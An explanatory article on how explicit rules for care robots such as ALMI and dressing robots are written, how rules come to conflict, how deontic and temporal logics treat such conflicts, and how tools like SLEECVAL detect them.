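# Conflicting rules in care robots: how they arise, how they are detected and how they are resolved

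## Care robots that follow explicit rules

A care robot helps a person, usually someone who is older or has a disability, with daily life in their own home or in a care home. It may fetch a saucepan, hold a sleeve open, give a reminder about medication or raise the alarm after a fall. Because it works close to people in their kitchens and bedrooms, its designers face questions that seldom come up with a factory robot, such as whether it should ask before touching someone and what it should do with an unwise order. One way to settle these questions is to give the robot explicit rules. These rules, which together form its rule set, include duties (call for help after a fall), prohibitions (do not open the curtains while the user is undressed) and usually some general duty to do what the user asks. Even if each rule is sensible alone, obeying one can make it impossible to obey another, which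 researchers call a normative conflict.

Many current robots choose their actions with models that are learned from training data and that nobody can read like a list of instructions. Designers still write explicit rules because they can check them for faults before the robot enters a home, and because a separate program can enforce them from outside the model. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "guardrails".

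### Two research robots

The University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)* project set out to show how a robot could safely support people with mild cognitive and motor impairments in their own homes. It uses PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm that reaches 87 cm and lifts 3 kg. A camera in the robot's head detects people and objects, and the robot can speak and recognise speech.

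ALMI's everyday job is to help the user cook a simple pasta dish. According to the University of Toronto, which keeps a repository of rules for such robots, ALMI talks the user through the steps, hands over ingredients and utensils, and tells the user where to find things it cannot reach or carry (a pan holding three litres of water is too heavy for it). It must also keep an up-to-date record of where household items are, track the cooking, and cope when the phone rings or somebody accidentally switches off the light.

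The robot's other job is to call for emergency support if it detects a fire or a person lying on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues, who use ALMI as their running example, report that the project defined both jobs with potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. The team built a prototype and filmed it responding to a simulated fall. ALMI is a proof of concept, and the evidence about it comes from a testbed and models, not from long-term use in people's homes.

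The term "dressing robot" covers both a household system described on paper and an arm in a laboratory. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes the household system, which was then under development. Actuators pick up the garment and handle it close to the user's body while cameras estimate the user's pose and the path of each limb. The user gives orders by voice or on a touch screen, and a smart watch takes biometric readings and detects falls. The robot can monitor the temperature, switch the lights and open or close the curtains through the home automation system, and it can contact a human support team by voice or video. Dressing is its main task, but it also watches over the user's well-being, as a human carer would do without thinking about it. The University of Toronto's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)*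 entry for the same kind of robot also lists medication reminders and companionship.

The laboratory work concentrates on robot-assisted dressing. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, describe a robot arm that helps someone put on a garment such as a jacket and uses force sensors to detect snags. After a snag, the robot asks the user for help through a chatbot, tries to free the garment by changing its path, or abandons the task safely. When the user reports pain, it slows down progressively and, if that is not enough, stops the task. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, divide the same task into stages that run from identifying the garment, through approaching the user and inserting the arm, to completion. Every stage has hazards, such as the user moving into the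 robot's path or the cameras losing track of the user.

### From a principle to a rule

Almost everyone would agree that a care robot should respect its user's autonomy, but a programmer can do little with that principle alone. Townsend and colleagues develop a way to turn such principles into instructions that a robot can carry out.

They begin with a list of principles that combines the seven basic duties of the moral philosopher W. D. Ross (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) with others from law, ethics guidelines and social custom. They leave the list unranked because they think the weight of a principle depends on the setting. For a dressing robot, the relevant principles include autonomy, privacy, benefiting the user and avoiding harm.

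A robot cannot yet act on any of these, so the next step is to find a workable stand-in for each, which Townsend and colleagues call a proxy. The proxies for autonomy are the user's assent to what the robot is about to do and the user's instructions. Avoiding harm splits into physical and psychological harm, and privacy into what other people can see and what happens to the user's data. The roboticists then list what the robot can sense and do, and the whole group works out which of these capabilities bears on which proxy. Voice recognition bears on assent, for example, because the robot can ask the user and recognise a "yes". Somebody can then write a rule, such as that the robot stops dressing a user who withholds assent. The curtain rule comes from combining the user's instructions with voice recognition and control of the curtains. Its first, crude version is that the robot opens the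 curtains whenever the user tells it to.

A robot's capabilities limit which rules it can follow, so a rule about distress is useless if the robot cannot detect distress. Sometimes engineers must add a capability to satisfy a rule. ALMI's robot could detect a person on the floor and call for help, but the official frameworks on AI ethics suggested that the person should have a say, so its designers added a check on whether the person assents to the call. The choice of hardware also affects which principles matter. An infrared motion sensor reveals little about the user, but a camera that does the same work raises a new privacy concern.

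Some of a principle's meaning can be lost when it is turned into a rule, and more when the robot applies that rule. Townsend and colleagues concede that a set of rules about privacy need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves, and the same is true of using assent as a proxy for a principle. Someone who would rather dress alone may politely say "yes" to help, which meets the rule requiring assent but not the principle behind it. If the speech recogniser mistakes a "no" for a "yes", the robot doesn't have even the person's assent. In both cases, the robot's log would show that it obeyed the rule.

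The group then refines the crude rules in further rounds, looking for concerns they raise, clashes between principles, and exceptions that would deal with both. It stops when another round would add nothing useful. The process depends on who takes part. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers in the discussion, and they expect some disagreements to survive it. The University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists four rule writers, with backgrounds in computer science, moral psychology, law and engineering. The list covers a respectable range of disciplines but includes no carer or prospective user. If a team cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues would have it cancel the robot, and they count that as a success of the process.

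These discussions draw on law, standards, care practice and the users themselves. The General Data Protection Regulation and the EU AI Act apply to ALMI, which its makers intend for use in the European Union. In England, regulations require care providers to protect the privacy and autonomy of the people they look after. Bodies such as the British Standards Institute publish guidance on the ethical design of robots, and governments continue to issue their own. The Global Times reported that China's Ministry of Science and Technology has issued guidelines that call for informed consent, human power to stop a robot at any time, and protective design for elderly or disabled users. Good care practice includes asking permission, closing the curtains before dressing someone and making sure the room is warm enough. Users add personal details that no general document could contain, such as the title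 they like to hear, the religious dress they wear, or a wish to go on making their own tea.

Engineers can also derive rules from what might go wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues took 146 requirements that an earlier study had derived from the hazards of robot-assisted dressing and rewrote them in a formal notation. They ended with 117 distinct requirements, because different hazards often led to the same one. Under one requirement, the robot must stop moving as soon as it loses track of the user. The researchers also replaced vague terms with numbers. Corrective action "in a timely manner" came to mean within 30 seconds, and detecting collisions with "a high level of accuracy" came to mean with a probability of at least 0.9. Both figures are based on a domain expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory. The researchers spent about ten hours with that expert over ten weeks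 to clear up ambiguous wording.

### The rule pattern

Ordinary English leaves too much open for a machine to check. The York and Toronto researchers therefore write their rules in a small formal language that still reads almost like English, so that lawyers and ethicists can follow it. They call the results SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules cover. The pattern is:

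> when *trigger* then *response* within *time* unless *condition*

Townsend and colleagues first state the curtain rule in plain words. If the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and tells the user why. They go on to add a second "unless" for a user who is highly distressed, and stacked exceptions of that sort take some care to read, as *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) illustrates by recasting the rule as a chain of "if", "then" and "else". Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give the rule a time limit and a formal shape:

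> when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

Names that start with a capital letter, such as OpenCurtainRequest and OpenCurtain, denote events, which happen at a particular moment. Falls, alarms and calls for help are also events, whether or not the robot causes them. Names that start with a lower-case letter, such as underDressed, denote measures, which are values the robot can read when it needs to. The room's temperature and whether the user assents are also measures.

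The response in a rule is either an obligation, which requires an event to happen within a stated time after the trigger, or a prohibition, which requires that an event not happen during that time. ALMI's rules, as given by Calinescu and colleagues, include both forms. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. After it finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

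In the fall rule, the "unless" clause replaces the original response with a new one. In the formal curtain rule, the clause has no response attached, so it only cancels the duty to open the curtains. ALMI's meal rule replaces the response, like the fall rule. The robot tells the user within ten minutes that it is time to eat, unless the user is busy, in which case it postpones the reminder.

A user's request is an event like any other, and the robot is obliged to act on OpenCurtainRequest only if a rule has that event as its trigger. Respect for the user's wishes therefore has to be written into the rule set, either request by request or through a general rule that covers all requests.

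### When the robot has obeyed a rule

Whether the robot has obeyed depends on what happened and when. Feng and colleagues define obedience over a trace, a timed record of events and measures. A trace is a finite sequence of states

$$(E_1, M_1, \delta_1),\ (E_2, M_2, \delta_2),\ \dots,\ (E_n, M_n, \delta_n)$$

in which $E_i$ is the set of events that happen at state $i$, $M_i$ gives every measure its value there, and $\delta_i$ is the time on the clock. The times always increase from one state to the next, though not necessarily by equal steps.

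Suppose a rule's trigger occurs at state $i$ and its response is the obligation "$e$ within $t$". The trace fulfils the obligation if $e$ happens at some state $j$ with $\delta_i \le \delta_j \le \delta_i + t$. A response at the moment of the trigger or exactly at the deadline is in time. The trace violates the obligation at state $j$ if $\delta_j = \delta_i + t$ and $e$ has happened at none of the states from $i$ to $j$. So a robot cannot violate a 30-minute obligation after ten minutes, even if it has done nothing. If a rule gives no time limit, $t$ is zero and the response must be immediate.

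The prohibition "not $e$ within $t$" has the same window. The trace fulfils the prohibition if $e$ happens at no state in the window, and otherwise violates it at the first state in the window where $e$ happens. The robot can therefore violate a prohibition at any point in the window but fulfils it only when the window ends, whereas it can fulfil an obligation early but violate it only at the deadline.

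Here is a three-step trace for the curtain rule, with times in minutes.

| State | Time | Event | Is the user undressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | OpenCurtainRequest | no |
| 2 | 12 | none | yes |
| 3 | 30 | OpenCurtain | no |

The user is dressed when the request arrives, so state 1 triggers the rule. The robot opens the curtains at minute 30, exactly at the deadline, so the trace fulfils the obligation. If OpenCurtain were missing from state 3, the trace would first violate the obligation there.

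The same request could instead trigger a prohibition, "not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes". The trace in the table violates this prohibition at state 3, because the robot opens the curtain at minute 30, which is still inside the window. With a limit of 20 minutes, the trace fulfils the prohibition, because only states 1 and 2 fall inside the window and the robot doesn't open the curtain at either.

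The definition of a violated obligation places the violation exactly at the deadline, so anyone who builds an example trace by hand should include a state there. If state 3 came at minute 31, the robot would have opened the curtains too late and the trace would not fulfil the obligation, but it would contain no state at which the violation occurs.

A trace obeys a rule if it fulfils the response every time the trigger occurs with the rule's condition met. A trace in which the trigger never occurs therefore obeys the rule by default. For example, if nobody mentions the curtains all day, the robot obeys the curtain rule even if it does nothing. The rule set permits whatever its obligations and prohibitions leave open, which is the behaviour found in the traces that obey every rule. The robot may do something in a given situation if it does so there in at least one of these traces.

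The two wordings of the curtain rule differ when an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains. Under the formal version, the robot has no duty to open them and no duty to keep them closed, so it may open them. Feng and colleagues use this rule as an example of one that is too weak to protect the user's privacy by itself. In the plain-words version from Townsend and colleagues, the exception also prohibits the robot from opening the curtains.

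Another gap arises because, under the formal definitions, a rule's condition matters only when the rule is triggered. In the trace above, a request at minute 0 creates a duty to open the curtains that falls due at minute 30, and the duty stands even though the user is undressed at minute 12. The robot would have to open the curtains even if the user were still undressed at minute 30.

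## How reasonable rules come to conflict

The duty to open the curtains by minute 30 can conflict with a rule that forbids opening them while the user is undressed. If the user is still undressed at the deadline, the robot must break one of the two rules. It could have kept both by opening the curtains in the first few minutes, before the user began to change, but neither rule required it to act that early.

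Rules can also conflict for reasons other than bad timing. Some conflicts show in the wording of the rules, so a program can find them by comparing the rules. Others depend on facts about the robot, the home or the user, and a program will miss them unless somebody supplies those facts.

### Five causes

In the simplest conflict, one rule requires an act that another forbids. Suppose an undressed user tells the robot to open the curtains at once. The general duty to do what the user asks requires the robot to open them, but a privacy rule forbids it. Because both rules refer to the same act, a program can detect the conflict without any information about curtains.

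Time windows can also overlap in a way that leaves no moment for a required act. ALMI's rules contain a case of this. Suppose the robot finds a person on the floor who does not assent to a call, so it must not call emergency support for four minutes. One minute later the smoke alarm goes off, and the robot must call within two minutes. Its time for calling runs from minute 1 to minute 3, which is entirely inside the forbidden period. If the alarm had gone off at minute 3 instead, the robot could have waited until just after minute 4 and still met its deadline at minute 5. In general, if an obligation runs from $a$ to $a+t$ and a prohibition of the same event runs from $b$ to $b+u$, the robot has no way out exactly when

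$$b \le a \quad\text{and}\quad a+t \le b+u.$$

If the obligation starts first, as in the curtain example, the robot can escape by acting before the prohibition begins.

Sometimes a robot can easily perform either of two duties but not both at once. One rule may require it to stay beside a person who has fallen until help arrives, and another to take a pan off the hob within a minute of its boiling over. If the pan boils over while the person is lying in the bedroom, the robot has to break one of the rules. This conflict can't be found from the wording of the rules alone, because it depends on the robot having only one body and on the distance to the kitchen.

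An act that one rule requires can also have an effect that another rule forbids. If the user falls while undressed, a safety rule may require the household dressing robot to video-call its support team so that they can look for injuries, while a privacy rule forbids letting anyone else see the user undressed. A checker can find this conflict only if someone has specified that a video call lets the team see the user.

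The fifth cause is a rule about what to do after the robot has broken another rule. For example, the robot should remind the user about the evening tablet, and if it fails to, it should report the missed reminder to the nurse. People can easily follow both instructions, but the obvious way of writing them in logic produces a contradiction.

### Why one conflict can spoil a whole rule set

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. In its standard system, $O p$ means that $p$ ought to be the case and $P p$ means that $p$ is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains these symbols by way of possible worlds, some of which are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual one. $O p$ is true if $p$ holds in every acceptable world, and $P p$ is true if it holds in at least one. The system assumes that there is always at least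 one acceptable world. If $O p$ and $O\neg p$ were both true, $p$ and not-$p$ would both hold in that world, which is impossible. The standard system therefore includes axiom D, also known as "No Conflicts":

$$O p \rightarrow \neg O\neg p$$

Let $p$ stand for "the robot opens the curtains". The general duty to obey the user gives $O p$, and the privacy rule gives $O\neg p$. By axiom D, $O p$ implies $\neg O\neg p$, which contradicts $O\neg p$. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that the robot ought to hide the user's tablets.

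Dropping axiom D does not solve this problem. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright explains how it returns through two principles that seem harmless. Aggregation combines two duties into a duty to do both, and inheritance makes whatever follows from a duty a duty too.

1. $O p$ (the duty to obey the user)
2. $O\neg p$ (the privacy rule)
3. $O(p \land \neg p)$ (from 1 and 2, by aggregation)
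4. $(p \land \neg p) \rightarrow q$ (classical logic, for any $q$ at all)
5. $O q$ (from 3 and 4, by inheritance)

Logicians call this result deontic explosion.

With inheritance, axiom D also applies to the less obvious clashes, if inheritance covers physical as well as logical consequences. If going to the kitchen means leaving the person on the floor, a duty to go there implies a duty to leave, which contradicts the duty to stay. The same reasoning applies to the video call example.

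Engineers can write rules in ordinary logic without the operator $O$, but then they have to decide for themselves whether to include axiom D. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the curtain rule into plain propositional logic, with one variable for an obligation to open the curtains and another for an obligation not to open them. In this logic, the two variables are unrelated, so both can be true without contradiction. To make a conflict appear as a contradiction, the engineer must add a formula saying that the two variables can't both be true, which is axiom D for a single act.

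### Two robots in a hospital

*Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) applies standard deontic logic to an example that Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello published in 2006. In the example, one hospital robot can switch off a patient's life support, and another can delay a patient's pain medication. There are four ethical codes, one of which is named O but is unrelated to the logic's obligation operator, also written O.

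| Code | Life-support robot | Medication robot |
|---|---|---|
| J | must end life support | no duty |
| J* | must end life support | must delay the medication |
| O | no duty | must not delay the medication |
| O* | must not end life support | must not delay the medication |

In the example, the best outcome is that life support continues and the medication arrives on time, and the worst is that both robots do their harmful act.

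To find out which code guarantees the best outcome, Furbach and Schon's team gave a theorem prover called Hyper the rules, the code, and the claim that some acceptable world lacks the best outcome. If these cannot all be true, the code guarantees the best outcome. Hyper proved this for O* in about 2.6 seconds. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014), a longer paper by the same three researchers, reports that J, J* and O all fail the test. O fails because it leaves the first robot free to end life support.

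If J* and O are both in force, the medication robot must delay the medication and must not delay it. The rules therefore contradict each other even before anyone adds the extra claim, so the test would succeed and the two codes would seem to guarantee the best outcome. They would also pass the corresponding test for the worst outcome. An engineer who ran only the first test would get a reassuring result from contradictory rules. It makes sense to check the rules for consistency first, which Furbach and colleagues list as a separate task for the prover.

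### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published his puzzle about broken duties in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Jones doesn't go. The tablet reminder has the same structure. Let $r$ stand for "the robot gives the reminder" and $n$ for "the robot reports a missed reminder to the nurse".

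| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The robot ought to give the reminder. | $O r$ |
| It ought to be that if the robot gives the reminder, it does not report a missed one. | $O(r \rightarrow \neg n)$ |
| If the robot does not give the reminder, it ought to report that. | $\neg r \rightarrow O n$ |
| The robot does not give the reminder. | $\neg r$ |

The first two lines yield $O\neg n$ and the last two yield $O n$, which violates axiom D, even though the four sentences describe an ordinary evening on which a robot forgot something.

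Writing both conditionals in the same form avoids the contradiction but distorts the meaning. If the third line becomes $O(\neg r \rightarrow n)$, it follows from the first line alone and adds nothing. So does $O(\neg r \rightarrow x)$ for any $x$, including "the robot doubles the dose". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why giving up axiom D is no better. The formulas still imply a dilemma that is absent from the English sentences, and that dilemma still makes everything obligatory. They also imply that the robot ought to both give the reminder and report that it did not, which is called the pragmatic oddity.

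The contradiction depends on which conclusions are drawn from a conditional duty. Under factual detachment, the robot has a duty to report because it has in fact missed the reminder. Under deontic detachment, it has a duty not to report because it ought to have given the reminder, and a robot that gives the reminder ought not to report. Accepting both kinds of detachment without limits produces the contradiction. A robot that has to decide what to do at nine in the evening needs some factual detachment, but too much also causes problems. Consider the rule "if the robot restrains the user, it ought to do so gently". If the robot is going to restrain the user, factual detachment gives it a duty to restrain the user gently, and by inheritance it then has a duty to restrain the user. James Forrester made this point in 1984 with the example of a man who is going to murder his mother.

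Carmo and Jones, whose 2002 solution is discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish ideal from actual obligations. The robot's ideal obligation is to give the reminder and report nothing, while its actual obligation is to report. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. Two other papers address the puzzle by allowing duties to be set aside. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires the obligations it derives to be consistent with the known facts, and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats norms as constraints that can be pre-empted.

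For care robots, the most natural solution is to keep track of time. The duty to remind runs until, say, eight o'clock, and the duty to report begins when that deadline has passed. A trace in which the robot misses the reminder and then reports the lapse breaks one rule and obeys another, without paradox. But because only a breach triggers the reporting rule, no trace can trigger it and also obey every rule. A checker that looks for such a trace will flag a sensible backup rule as a conflict.

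### Whether a conflict is a fault in the rules

Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable, but Wright thinks this is false as a description of the law. Suppose one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases. If a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base, drivers who reach it cannot obey both laws. Wright therefore reads Kant as demanding that lawmakers keep the laws the state enforces consistent. On this reading, a conflict between laws is a defect that somebody with authority has to repair.

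In Wright's other example, a minor has intentionally killed someone, and one statute requires punishment for intentional killing while another forbids punishing minors. A court can exempt minors from the first statute, exclude intentional killing from the second, or state which of them prevails. Wright argues that until a court does one of these, any decision to punish or not to punish is wrongful coercion.

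That argument depends on the special standing of public law, which few of a care robot's rules have. Leaving it unsettled whether the robot should fetch a cardigan or finish the washing-up does not coerce the user. A more modest version of the argument does apply to care robots. The people who write the robot's rules can change them before it enters the home, and they are better placed than the robot to decide between privacy and obedience.

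The opposing tradition holds that duties can clash even when nobody has made a mistake in writing them down. W. D. Ross, whose list of duties Townsend and colleagues drew on, thought that keeping promises and preventing harm are both prima facie duties, meaning that each binds us unless a weightier duty overrides it. He also thought that no fixed ranking settles which duty is weightier. An overridden duty still counts for something, so someone who breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should make it up to the person they let down. Similarly, the full curtain rule requires a robot that leaves the curtains closed to tell the user why.

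Ross still believed that one duty ultimately overrides the other. Bernard Williams in 1965 and Bas van Fraassen in 1973 defended conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* shows how this position can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the robot ought to stay with the fallen person and ought to go to the kitchen, but cannot do both. By aggregation, it ought to do both. If "ought" implies "can", it can do both, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. Williams and van Fraassen reject aggregation, so on their view the robot ought to do each but has no duty to do both.

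Their best-known evidence is guilt. Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French, and who would rightly have felt guilty either way. If guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, he would have done wrong whichever he chose. Critics reply that regret explains the case just as well. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain without having done anything wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) argues that violating an obligation is not always wrong, so a choice between two obligations need not be a genuine dilemma. Whoever is right, the argument from guilt is little help with robots, because nobody expects them to feel remorse. The duty to explain or make amends does apply to robots, and Ross's view already includes it.

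Symmetrical cases are harder for those who deny that dilemmas exist. If two residents of a care home fall at the same moment, one rule may require the robot to go to each of them immediately. Ranking the rules cannot help, because both demands come from the same rule. The usual reply is that the real duty is to help one or the other, as most people would say of a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning swimmers. A rule writer who accepts that reply will rewrite the rule, perhaps so that the robot goes to the nearer person and calls staff for the other.

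In practice, both camps would have someone decide in advance what the robot should do when duties conflict. They disagree about whether the overridden duty still applies. If it does, the robot may still owe the user an explanation or may have to carry out the duty later.

### Logics that tolerate conflict

Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, observes that conflicts look common although standard deontic logic makes them impossible, and asks what the right principles would be if conflicts can happen. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus say that a conflict-tolerant logic must at least prevent $O A$ and $O\neg A$ from together implying $O B$ for an arbitrary $B$. Every way of doing this gives up some inference that people ordinarily rely on.

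The following argument is a useful test. After a fall, the robot must call the nurse or the user's daughter. It must not call the daughter. Therefore it must call the nurse.

Paraconsistent logics block the explosion because in them a contradiction does not imply everything. Most of them also disallow the step from "nurse or daughter" and "not daughter" to "nurse", so they fail the test. *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, by Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, starts from Goble's logic P, which instead gives up aggregation, the rule for combining duties. P also fails the test, because the conclusion follows only if the two duties are combined.

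Combining duties only when the robot could fulfil them together restores the call to the nurse. This restriction does not prevent the explosion on its own, although Wright counts it among the repairs that do. Given $O p$ and $O\neg p$, inheritance turns $O p$ into $O(p \lor q)$. This duty is compatible with $O\neg p$, so the two combine into $O((p \lor q) \land \neg p)$, and $O q$ follows for any $q$ that is compatible with not-$p$. Van der Torre and Tan block this derivation by requiring a reasoner to combine duties first and draw weaker duties from them only afterwards. This prevents the explosion while still allowing the robot to derive the call to the nurse.

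Goble has also proposed restricting inheritance, so that a duty to perform an act extends to what the act entails only if the act is permissible. When the robot both must and must not open the curtains, opening them is not permissible, so nothing further follows from the duty to open them. The drawback is that the robot cannot even conclude that it ought to go to the window.

John Horty recast van Fraassen's proposal in terms of defaults, which are rules that hold unless something defeats them. His method finds the largest sets of duties that an agent can fulfil together. On a bold reading, the robot ought to do whatever at least one of these sets requires, so it ought to open the curtains and ought to leave them closed, but has no duty to do both. On a cautious reading, it ought to do only what every set requires, so it has no duty either way about the curtains. On both readings, new information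 can cancel an old conclusion, which classical logic does not allow. Designers who write exceptions into rules also accept this departure from classical logic, usually willingly.

Wright complains that the weakened logics avoid contradictions without making anybody repair the rules. Wright considers the cautious reading no better, because it leaves open whether to punish the minor when a court has to decide. Wright would have the machine list the consistent alternatives and then require a choice of exactly one. A weakened logic is still useful for a robot already at work, though, because a conflict over the curtains should not stop the robot from working out whom to call after a fall.

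### Marcus's definition of consistency

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a dilemma does not show the underlying rules to be inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. ALMI's two rules about emergency calls meet this definition, because the robot can always follow both in a home where a fire never coincides with a refused call. Marcus still thought that dilemmas were real, even when they arose from consistent principles.

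Marcus's logical point holds, but her definition of consistency is very easy to satisfy. For example, a robot cannot follow both "when the user says good morning, open the curtains at once" and "when the user says good morning, do not open the curtains" once the user has said good morning. Yet the rules are consistent by her definition, because there is a possible world in which nobody ever says it. Conditional rules will nearly always pass for the same reason. Defining consistency as the existence of a trace that obeys every rule has the same problem, since a trace in which nothing triggers the rules obeys them all.

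*Consistency of Rules and Norms* gives a stricter definition, under which a set of rules is inconsistent if all their conditions could hold at once, with no exception applying, and their consequences are incompatible. The good-morning rules are inconsistent by this definition. So are the duty to obey the user and the privacy rule about curtains, because an undressed user can ask for the curtains to be opened. The definition takes background constraints into account, so a designer can rule out combinations of conditions that cannot occur in a particular home.

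The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more practical objection to Marcus. A criminal defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. Knowing that these duties never clash in a world where clients don't lie doesn't help the lawyer. A care robot's designer has a similar problem, and needs to know whether the robot's rules are realizable. This is a stronger property, which means that the robot can comply whatever the user and the home do.

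### Whether temporal logic can express obligations

Most tools for checking rules over time rely on temporal logic, which describes what happens along a sequence of states. $G p$ means that $p$ holds from now on, and $F p$ means that $p$ holds now or at some later time. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argued that such a logic may be unsuited to norms, because it is possible to violate an obligation and sometimes to make up for the violation afterwards.

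His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, that could easily apply to a robot that has a camera and reads heart rates. The act forbids collecting personal information ($A$) without a court order ($C$). Anyone who collects it illegally is excused if they destroy it unread ($B$). The act also forbids collecting medical information ($D$) unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

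Suppose somebody without a court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information unread. That excuses the first offence, but they never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all of them agreed. His temporal formulas nevertheless classify the conduct as compliant. One of them is

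$$G\neg A \rightarrow G\neg D$$

which he intended to mean that if $A$ is forbidden, so is $D$. What it literally means is that if $A$ never happens, $D$ never happens. Here $A$ did happen, so the formula is true whatever the collector does about $D$.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation is at fault. Governatori had written "permitted" as "will happen at some time", which means something quite different. They gave a formula for exactly the sequences that violate the act:

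$$F(\neg C \land (D \lor (A \land \neg F B)))$$

The formula is true if, at some time, there is no court order and somebody collects either medical information or personal information that nobody later destroys. Governatori's example satisfies the formula, so it correctly counts as a violation.

Another way to represent norms is to label the states in which somebody has broken one, which makes a violation an ordinary fact about a state. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) reports that this labelling is enough to handle certain paradoxes and duties that arise from a breach. Feng and colleagues' definition of obedience similarly identifies the state at which a trace violates a rule.

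Governatori had conceded from the start that he had shown only that one formalisation fails. His remaining complaint was that people must first work out for themselves which sequences are illegal, so they learn nothing new from checking against the resulting formulas. The formula that Alechina and colleagues give does depend on such work, because the act ties $D$ to a permission and they replaced the permission with the court order on which it depends. People who write SLEEC rules have to do the same, since the conditions in those rules refer to measures and never to what another rule permits. This is a reasonable amount of work for a few dozen household rules, but it might not be for a statute full of cross-references.

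Governatori also conjectures that the paradox will affect any logic that permits any act that occurs in at least one legal state and treats a state as legal even if it includes a violation that somebody has made up for. This can happen in a care robot if a single rule requires it to stay out of the bathroom unless invited, or else to leave at once and apologise. A trace in which the robot enters uninvited, leaves at once and apologises obeys that rule, so under the definition of what the rule set permits, the robot may enter uninvited. If the prohibition and the apology are separate rules, the same trace breaks the prohibition.

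## Checking whether all the rules can be obeyed together

A trace in which nothing happens satisfies almost any rule set, so a useful check has to look for situations where the rules apply. Two families of tools do this for SLEEC rules. One compares the rules in pairs and searches for a moment when the robot is stuck. The other translates the whole rule set into logic and runs a solver on it. Overlapping teams at York and Toronto built both, but the tools sometimes differ in what they count as a conflict.

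### Two rules at a time

Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, introduced SLEECVAL, the first of the pairwise tools. It translates each rule into a process, a description of every sequence of events that the rule allows. The processes are written in tock-CSP, a timed version of communicating sequential processes, which is a notation for systems whose parts run at the same time. In tock-CSP, an event called *tock* marks each tick of time, and a process can block it like any other event. To represent a deadline, a process allows the permitted number of tocks, then blocks the next one until the robot does what the rule requires.

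The full translation appears in a later paper, *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Each rule's process has two stages. In the first, the process waits for the trigger and lets the response happen freely. When the trigger occurs, the process reads any measures in the rule's condition and, if they meet the condition, moves to the second stage. For the obligation "$e$ within $d$", the second stage allows at most $d$ tocks before $e$. For the prohibition "not $e$ within $d$", it allows $d$ tocks and nothing else. The process then goes back to waiting for the trigger.

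To compare two rules, the tool runs their processes side by side and lets a shared event happen only when both processes allow it. A model checker called FDR then explores every state the pair can reach. If it finds a state in which nothing can happen, not even a tock, the pair has deadlocked and the two rules conflict. FDR returns the sequence of events that led to the deadlock.

In the 2023 paper, one rule requires a dressing robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request, and another forbids opening them if the user is undressed. FDR's counterexample consists of the request, a reading that the user is undressed, and three tocks, each marking one second. At that point, a fourth tock would break the first rule, and opening the curtains would break the second.

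Because FDR tries every possible timing, it also finds clashes between rules whose triggers come at different moments. The 2025 paper gives the example of a firefighting drone. One rule requires the drone to go home within a minute of a low-battery warning if the air is cool, and another forbids it to go home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR reports a sequence in which the drone sounds its alarm 13 seconds after the warning and a deadlock occurs 47 seconds later.

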